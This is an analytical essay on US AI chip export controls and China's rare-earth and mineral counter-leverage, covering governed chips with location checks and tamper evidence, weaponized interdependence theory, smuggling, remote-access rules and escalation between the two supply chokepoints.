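# Weaponized interdependence and escalation dominance in AI chip sanctions

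## Chip sanctions, chokepoints and the threat to punish tampering

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States and a few close allies control the supply of advanced AI chips, and since 2022 the US government has restricted their export to China. China controls other goods that those countries need, among them gallium, rare-earth magnets and many legacy chips (chips made with older methods and still used in cars, appliances, factories and weapons). Either side can therefore hurt the other by refusing to sell. According to *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026), the American firm Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China does roughly 90 percent of the world's rare-earth refining.

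Chips reach China despite the American restrictions. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. Partly for this reason, researchers and some members of Congress want safeguards on the chips that would let someone other than the owner verify or limit where a chip runs or what it does. A governed chip is one with such safeguards, built in or attached. Tampering means defeating the safeguards, physically or digitally.

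A government with good laboratories and thousands of these chips may well manage to tamper with them. Some proposals therefore try to ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, rather than to prevent it. But detection deters a government only if it expects to be punished. The punishment would have to come from the enforcing state, which controls the supply of chips, and the target state may have strong means of retaliation, as China showed with its rare-earth controls in 2025.

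### Governed chips

The concept of "on-chip governance mechanisms" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The concept has two main parts. Verification lets a chip's user prove a claim about its use, such as how much computation a training run took, without revealing sensitive data. An operating licence ties the chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews, much as some software stops working when a subscription lapses. Some products already use similar features. iPhones block unauthorised applications with on-chip features, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

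The location check is among the closest to use of the safeguards that would be new to AI chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and maintain over several years.

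Jacob Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared timed location checks with other methods, including physical, mail-in and video inspections and satellite positioning, to see which were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed location checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks did. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise still wants inspectors as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious readings.

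A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. Limits on use would have to come from counters that add up the chip's computation or from its operating licence. In one design from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. Data centre inspections need no new technology, but they are labour-intensive and leave gaps between visits. The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore combines inspectors, cameras and on-chip mechanisms.

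Ansari graded 20 safeguard mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip security strong enough, and Ansari cites a further four years before the new chips would be in wide enough use.

Governed chips are hard to secure because their owners are also their most likely attackers. Ordinary chip security protects customers from outsiders. Under rules on AI use, however, the people with physical access to the chip have a motive to break its safeguards, and a government that did so secretly could gain a military advantage, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip checks as severe and unsolved. It also notes that hardware flaws usually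 remain after manufacture, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure meant to withstand even state-level attackers, but concedes, in a passage Ansari quotes, that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Chips that are only tamper-evident are therefore appealing. An attack on such a chip leaves a permanent mark that an inspector can find later. A tamper-proof chip, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the term, loses its capabilities when somebody breaks in. CNAS treats tamper evidence as a promising next step, and possibly a sufficient one where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari goes further and argues that it is the right standard against states. The model is the International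 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors cannot stop a government from diverting nuclear material but have a fair chance of noticing.

As with IAEA safeguards, a broken seal is only evidence, and somebody has to act on it. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, but that duty ends with the report. In principle, the supplier could punish tampering by declining to renew the chip's licence. Ansari expects importing states to resist this arrangement because it would let a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, remotely disable everyone else's AI hardware. The IAEA has no such power over reactors. A state that has defeated one safeguard may also have defeated the licence. That leaves penalties from outside the chip, above all a refusal to sell the state any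 more chips.

### How a network becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, offers a theory of why a refusal to deal can do so much damage. The phrase means using control over a central point in an economic network to spy on or coerce others who depend on it. Farrell and Newman think that the important networks grew more lopsided over time. An older liberal tradition, which they trace to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, held that lopsided networks would even out, and that globalisation made coercion less effective because it made countries vulnerable to each other.

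A network consists of points, such as banks or websites, and the ties between them. In many economic networks, a few points, the hubs, have a great many ties and most have hardly any. Farrell and Newman give several reasons for this. Newcomers tend to attach themselves to points that already have many ties. A payment system or a social network becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Central firms see more of the business and learn faster, which makes them better partners. Once a hub exists, no single firm gains much by leaving unless the others leave too, so the pattern reinforces itself. Businesses create hubs by pursuing efficiency, without a political plan, and governments find out later that a hub is on their territory.

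A state that controls a hub gains two kinds of power. The panopticon effect is the ability to collect the information that passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few central observers can watch everyone. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit or penalise others' use of the hub.

Farrell and Newman set two conditions for a state to weaponize a network hub. The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. It must also have domestic laws and agencies that can exploit the position. They cite the internet as a case where the United States met the first condition but only half of the second. American agencies gathered vast amounts of data from companies on American soil, but Washington had more or less committed itself to leaving online business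 alone and lacked the legal means to make those companies cut other countries off.

SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions, shows both effects. A group of European and American banks started it in 1973, with headquarters near Brussels, to replace slow and insecure telegrams. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 SWIFT could still turn down an international anti-money-laundering body that wanted its records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury subpoenaed its records, and SWIFT was in a poor position to refuse because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, partly under American pressure, used SWIFT as a chokepoint by barring it from serving listed Iranian banks. Lifting that ban became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks that followed.

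Farrell and Newman offer the Iran case as a "plausibility probe", which seems about right. Iran was under other sanctions at the same time, so the case is better evidence that a cut-off hurts and that offering to lift it helps in negotiations than that a cut-off alone changes a government's policy. Iran also had no financial hub of its own to retaliate with, whereas Farrell and Newman already counted China among the few powers that increasingly controlled hubs. They expected targets to respond by isolating themselves, building alternatives, or using network effects against the sender.

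### Telling a chokepoint from a large market share

The vocabulary spread quickly and was used loosely. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a 2021 collection of essays, Drezner complained that, judging by public commentary, anything and everything had become a weapon. Fishman, who directs a centre for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, offers three tests for a true chokepoint: one country or a coalition of close allies must hold a near-monopoly, buyers must have no short-term substitute, and the cut-off must harm the target much more than the country imposing it.

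Medical masks fail Fishman's test for a chokepoint. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when China held back exports to fight the coronavirus at home, American shelves emptied. But masks are simple and need little capital to make. By the summer they were plentiful again, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Drezner likewise judges that fears of Chinese leverage over medical supplies proved exaggerated. Still, a few months was a long time for a hospital in March 2020, so what counts as "short term" in Fishman's test depends on a judgement about how long the target can hold out.

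Refined rare earths qualify as a chokepoint. China's share is close to 90 percent, and a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent forecast that breaking China's hold would take two years, which Fishman treats as optimistic. To compare the harm to each side, Fishman starts with the roughly $3.4 billion China earned from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He contrasts this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that a 30 percent disruption to the American supply of just one of these metals, neodymium, would cut US GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how fast manufacturers can adapt, but even if this one were a hundred times too high, the loss would exceed China's entire export earnings from the trade.

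Rare earths fit Farrell and Newman's theory less well than SWIFT does, because a refinery does not become more useful to its customers as it gains more of them. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from the older idea of reliance on a single supplier. Fishman cares less about the distinction and writes that states, given the choice, "weaponize dependence". But the distinction affects how long the leverage lasts. Drezner expects reliance on one supplier to be easier to escape than reliance on a whole network, though he also thinks that technologies with massive fixed costs are harder to disrupt, and refineries and chip plants both have such costs.

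The third test has a larger gap. It includes what a country loses through its own cut-off, which for China is some export revenue, but omits the target's response. A country can hold a perfect chokepoint by Fishman's standards and still regret using it, because the target holds one too. The harm a target can do in return by restricting what it controls is its counter-leverage. In a contest between the supplier of AI chips and the supplier of rare earths, this may be the greatest harm either side faces.

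### What a cut-off is for

The importance of counter-leverage depends on what the cut-off is meant to achieve. Attrition, in Fishman's terms, weakens an adversary by denying it technology, capital or markets, with no expectation that it will change its behaviour. He classes the American chip controls as attrition because they aimed to keep "as large of a lead as possible", in the words of former national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Deterrence uses a threat to stop a government from crossing a line, as the Biden administration tried to do with its warnings to Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Compellence uses pressure to make a government change an existing policy, as the Trump administration attempted with its "maximum pressure" campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

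Using sanctions for attrition leaves less leverage for deterrence. Fishman's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. To deter one by economic means, Washington should let China grow more dependent on American technology and keep the cut-off in reserve. To make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut China off now, but that leaves it with less to threaten later.

Governed chips raise the same difficulty. A threat to stop sales if the buyer tampers is deterrence, and it works only on a buyer who is receiving chips and wants more. A state already under a full embargo that relies on smuggled or domestically made chips has little more to lose from that penalty. Once inspectors have found broken seals, demanding that the buyer restore the safeguards is compellence, and ending sales permanently so that the buyer falls behind is attrition. In each case, the enforcing state must be willing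 to bear the target's response, and its threat is credible only if the target believes it is willing.

The first question is whether the United States and its allies, or China, could win an exchange of cut-offs at every level of severity, which strategists call escalation dominance. The second is when, given that answer, a state tempted to tamper with its chips would expect to be punished.

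## How control of AI chips gives leverage, and where it leaks

American companies design most advanced AI chips, but making them requires Dutch and Japanese machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Washington can therefore cut a buyer off completely only if the governments of those other countries cooperate or American law reaches companies on their territory, and in practice it relies on both.

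### From design software to finished chip

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialised design software. American companies dominate this market, so Washington needs the least help here.

The most important tools for making AI chips are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, while Tokyo Electron of Japan and several American firms make other essential equipment. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article that compares today's export controls with those of the Cold War, the second Trump administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict the two companies' staff from servicing machines at Chinese plants. Bills before the Senate in November 2026 would compel both allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers,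 according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's processors. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the best lithography machines, so its chips are less dense than TSMC's. The research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch does not expect China to make comparable lithography machines until after 2030.

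An AI processor is of little use without memory that can supply it with data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, are leading suppliers. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM.

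The last step is the finished accelerator, where Nvidia's dominance gives Washington direct control over the seller. But Nvidia could not replace TSMC or the Korean memory makers if they stopped supplying it, and a Chinese rival that could buy from them would need Nvidia much less. American leverage at this step therefore depends on denying China access to the earlier steps as well.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

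Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the country. The foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad, which can require an American export licence if their maker used American technology, software or equipment to produce them.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. The chip would never enter the United States, but TSMC would still need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, because its plant uses American tools. If TSMC ships without one, it risks penalties and the loss of American supplies. The rule reaches widely because nearly every advanced chip plant uses some American equipment.

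BIS has widened the rule several times, including in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it extended the advanced computing version to more destinations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. That version now applies worldwide, and BIS kept it when it scrapped most of the surrounding Biden-era regulations in November 2026.

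Some restricted parts still get past the rule. When investigators took apart Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The rule also irritates the countries whose companies have to obey it. The Cold War precedent is CoCom, an informal arrangement through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld military technology from the Soviet bloc. Members cheated even though they had a common enemy and little trade at stake. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter, and an investigation traced the improvement to milling machines from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. Washington's attempts to impose its controls on allied companies caused political crises within the alliance. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts worse friction today, because the allies trade far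 more with China than they did with the Soviet Union and feel less threatened by it.

### What a cut-off does over time

In 2018 the US government barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American products for violating sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE halted its main operations. It needed a constant supply of components because every phone or base station it sold used another set.

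A data centre does not use up its chips in this way. If Nvidia stopped all sales tomorrow, the chips already in China would keep working for years. The buyer would lose only the computing power it would otherwise have bought.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of that loss. They imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Suppose all foreign supply had stopped that day and Huawei had still made the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from it in 2026. China's computing power would have grown by nearly half over the year. But Nvidia alone would have added about 23 million H100-equivalents elsewhere, and China's share of the total would have fallen from about 9 percent to about 6 percent. The calculation leaves out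 other Chinese chipmakers, but it also counts Huawei chips that contain foreign memory.

A full embargo would hurt China's position relative to its rivals more each year, but it would never shut down a data centre. This makes tampering harder to deter, because a state that already held enough governed chips for one secret project could tamper with them and perhaps finish the project before the lost growth mattered.

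A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, unlike one that buys them, can lose access as soon as the owner closes its account. Cutting off rentals would therefore resemble the ZTE case more than a ban on chip sales would. The growth of renting is a leak in the controls, but it also creates a new source of leverage.

### The lead in late 2026

Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs, then worked out how much power the buildings could use and how many Huawei chips would fit. Their estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as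 much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap in production is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is also much weaker, Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the high end of Epoch's range.

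Even this overstates what China can make alone. About half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply in bulk. About 430,000 more depend on stockpiled or smuggled Korean HBM, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

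SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* sounds much more optimistic about Huawei. It estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips. The two assessments are compatible, however, because SemiAnalysis counts processors, while Epoch counts only chips that have the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need. Together they suggest that HBM is the tightest American chokepoint for now, and Korean companies control much of the supply.

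Comparisons of raw computing power somewhat understate Huawei's capacity. Measured by how fast its chips move data in and out of memory, which matters a lot when a finished model answers users, its output on Chinese HBM would rise to about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by wiring more of them together. One of its current systems joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications indicate.

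### What Washington chooses to sell

The size of the lead also depends on American sales policy, which has tightened and loosened. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within the earlier export limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export it, and in July Washington relented. By then Beijing was turning against the chip, and sales did not resume.

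Attention moved to the H200, a far stronger chip that exceeds the control threshold for processing performance almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced BIS's presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, an outside laboratory has to test every shipment, the recipient has to screen remote users, and the applicant has to list any remote users based in China or several other countries. Three months later, Epoch AI still considered the effect on legal shipments uncertain. The ban on Nvidia's most advanced chips remained in place in November.

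The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports to China in 2026 and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China. If Washington approved the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's more recent Blackwell generation, the ratio would drop below four. If it also approved comparable chips from every other American company, China could come out slightly ahead in the most aggressive scenario. These export scenarios are upper-end cases that assume China would buy on a huge scale, but a policy change in Washington could still close the gap faster than any smuggling ring.

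### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives central estimates of 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, close to the estimate of more than 450,000 for the two years. Many were recent models, so their combined computing power equaled that of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total.

Most smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch used two methods. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, a total of nearly 300,000, and scaled that total up to account for undetected cases. The second estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China, where the trade is legal, and how many chips each one sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.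 This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both methods draw on some of the same press investigations.

A few large operations account for most of those allegations. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says such schemes are possible because the chips are mostly made outside the United States, beyond the easy reach of American police, and may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches them on.

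Diplomatic concerns can also slow enforcement. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that their investigation went back to 2024. If Trump was right, fear of Beijing's reaction had already weakened enforcement of an ordinary export rule.

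### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

China may soon get more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them in. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Figures from the South China Morning Post, relayed by ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put this remote capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's expected output for the year.

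Renting was legal because export law covered the movement of physical goods. A Chinese-owned company already needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that it could not have bought without a licence.

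BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect immediately. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

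"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The threshold is low, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large job among several sites.

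The rule also applies after chips are sold. A data centre that bought chips for European customers may need a licence if it later offers them to a Chinese company. American controls usually exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this rule does not. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

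Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also leaves certain chip designers with fewer ways to convince a foreign factory that their product is not a restricted AI chip. BIS says governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Beijing called the rule a breach of its understandings with Washington and warned of countermeasures.

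The rule's effect will depend on licensing decisions and enforcement, and neither has much of a record yet. Strict licensing could remove a large share of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Generous licensing would let the renting continue but allow Washington to stop it later. That may be more useful for punishing tampering, because the target would have something it could lose quickly.

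### When the target refuses the chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks from backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20 and restricted its import.

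Ansari expects importing states to resist operating licences for much the same reason. Chinese officials raised their objection before Nvidia had sold China any chips required to carry such safeguards.

Beijing may have had other motives, such as creating a market for Huawei or improving its position in trade talks. China also lost fairly little by refusing the H20, since Nvidia had weakened it on purpose. Giving up H200s would hurt Chinese developers much more, and Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. But the episode shows that the Chinese government will sometimes overrule its companies' preferences. If it refused governed chips altogether, the enforcing state could neither inspect them nor threaten to stop their supply.

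### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. As early as January 2023, *The Illusion of Controls* in Foreign Affairs cited semiconductors as proof that countries "cannot easily weaponize interdependence", especially in supply chains. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points to Huawei, which American sanctions were supposed to have crippled, but which diversified, developed its own operating system and came back arguably stronger. The Soviet Union also obtained plenty of Western technology, but its economy was bad at using it, a weakness China's economy does not share.

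The main argument for selling chips to China is that if Nvidia meets the demand, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve. But Huawei does not seem to be short of customers. It is limited by memory and lithography, and would be whether or not Nvidia sold in China. The researcher Lennart Heim made a similar point in The Wire China in reply to an Nvidia report against the controls. Nvidia had drawn attention to Huawei's stockpile of processors from TSMC, and Heim asked why Huawei would need TSMC if it could make enough itself.

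The critics have a stronger case on software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding their faults. Huawei's are much worse. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia. Export controls push more Chinese developers to work with Huawei's chips and software, and Epoch AI thinks their complaints and fixes could gradually make the software competitive. This drawback will grow the longer the controls last.

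So far the hardware limits have mattered more. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for a faster schedule that Huawei announced in September 2026 and still expect the company to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

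But a country can be four years behind and still have enough chips for its purpose. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in electronics for decades and was a dangerous military rival throughout. Epoch AI roughly calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Huawei's output would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's, but it would be at least six times as much as all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025, and it would not depend on an American licence.

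## How control of minerals and magnets gives leverage, and how it wears off

China's best means of retaliation lie near the start of the supply chain, in materials that manufacturers buy in small amounts and struggle to replace. Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Four of them (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) account for 96 percent of the market's value, according to *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026) for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Those four go into the permanent magnets that car motors, wind turbines and guided missiles use to turn electricity into motion or motion into electricity. The world market for rare-earth oxides was worth only about $6 billion in 2024.

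### From ore to magnet

Rare earths occur mixed together in ore. A mine crushes and concentrates the ore, and a separation plant uses solvents to split the elements into pure oxides. Because the elements are so alike chemically, this takes hundreds of steps, uses a lot of energy and causes heavy pollution. A refinery then turns each oxide into metal. To make the most common strong magnets, manufacturers melt neodymium with iron and boron, mill the alloy into a very fine powder, press the powder into blocks and heat them until the particles fuse. They then cut, coat and magnetise the blocks.

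China's share of world mining of light rare earths, which include neodymium and praseodymium, fell from 97 percent in 2010 to 58 percent in 2024. But China still does 88 percent of the separation and 93 percent of the metal refining. For heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium, China accounts for 98 percent of mining (counting mines in Myanmar that supply Chinese plants), 97 percent of separation and 95 percent of refining. China also makes about 90 percent of permanent magnets.

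A new mine outside China does little by itself, because nearly all the world's concentrate passes through Chinese plants. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank (ECB) paper by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, explains that American exports of rare-earth compounds to China are mostly impure mixtures, which can polish glass but can't be used in magnets until they are separated. The US surplus with China in these compounds, which appears in one reading of the trade statistics, is therefore misleading.

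Bogmans and colleagues consider separation and refining the most critical stages, since a new plant needs billions of dollars, years of permitting and scarce expertise. Magnet-making is easier to expand, and the United States, Japan and Europe all have established producers, but those producers still need metal. A country that builds only refineries will keep buying Chinese magnets. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* finds that the world generally imports more critical minerals inside Chinese magnets, wafers and batteries than as raw materials.

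Heavy rare earths are a harder problem than light ones. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium keep a magnet working at high temperatures, such as those inside an electric car's motor. On a scale where 100 means that no adequate substitute exists, heavy rare earths score 78 on average, compared with 57 for other elements, and dysprosium currently has no substitute. Mines outside China already produce enough light rare earths for the rest of the world, but few known deposits of heavy ones lie outside China and Myanmar.

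### Gallium, germanium and antimony

China has also restricted three materials that are not rare earths. Gallium goes into LEDs and specialised radar chips, and China produces nearly all of it. Germanium goes into fibre-optic cable, infrared lenses and some chips, and China refines more than half the world's supply. Antimony hardens ammunition and is used in night-vision goggles and flame retardants, and China mines roughly half of it.

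Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for antimony in 2024, and in December 2024 it banned sales of all three to the United States. Prices jumped, but American consumption of gallium and germanium barely changed over 2023 and 2024. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this largely to shipments through third countries. But most of that period preceded the ban, so the consumption figures are better evidence of the effects of licensing than of a ban. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) rates gallium as the hardest of the three to replace and germanium as easier, since Canada and the United States could produce it.

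The losses look small next to the American economy. *Quantifying potential effects of China's gallium and germanium export restrictions* (2024), a US Geological Survey (USGS) study, estimated that a complete halt to Chinese exports would cost the United States $3.1 billion for gallium (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion) and $0.4 billion for germanium. USGS expected makers of semiconductor devices to bear more than 40 percent of the loss.

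A later USGS model in *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) gives $1.4 billion for gallium, $0.8 billion for germanium and $129 million for antimony. It assumes that China cuts off sales only to the United States, which may explain the lower figure for gallium but not the higher one for germanium. Washington could tolerate losses of this size. The danger is to particular products, such as military sensors, whose production can stop over a shortage worth little money.

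### Licences as a weapon

China can usually apply pressure through export licensing, without announcing an embargo. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a government licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium, and of magnets containing any of the seven. The Commerce Ministry can approve an application, refuse it or leave it undecided. A slow approval has much the same effect as a refusal on a factory that keeps only a few weeks of parts.

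In May 2025 China's magnet exports were about 70 percent lower than a year before. The disruption spread well beyond the official list, to ordinary magnets that needed no licence. Beijing had caused a severe shortage, but it ended the shortage within months without repealing the rule, and exports returned to double-digit annual growth.

Licensing also lets Beijing choose which countries to hurt most. Aguilar and colleagues found that exports to Western countries fell more steeply in April and May 2025 than exports to China's closer partners in Southeast Asia. Approvals later became a bargaining tool. In October 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesman said China would keep helping European buyers with their licences and hoped Europe would resolve cases involving Chinese companies in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*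 (2026). The newspaper is state-owned, so its report is good evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send Europe.

Applicants for Chinese export licences may have to disclose their supply chains and identify their final customers. *Chained to China*, a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that Beijing can use this information to map foreign industries and find its next points of leverage. This resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, though here the information comes from application forms rather than from traffic through a network. The requirement is especially awkward for weapons makers, which must describe their needs to a potential enemy or go without.

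Beijing can also set conditions on who uses the material. In February 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese companies and restricted foreign firms from reselling them such goods. It also targeted TDK, a major Japanese maker of rare-earth magnets. Rhodium Group fears that such measures could hold back the companies that might replace Chinese suppliers.

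### The October 2025 rule

On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths and some processing equipment. It also claimed authority for the first time over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, noted that even trace Chinese content could make a product subject to the restrictions. A Japanese company that made magnets with Chinese dysprosium could have needed Beijing's permission to sell them to an American customer.

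China suspended these measures for a year in November 2025 as part of the two presidents' truce. A year later it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The new deadline is 10 January 2027. The licences introduced in April 2025 remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out, so the truce has removed only a threatened expansion of the licensing system.

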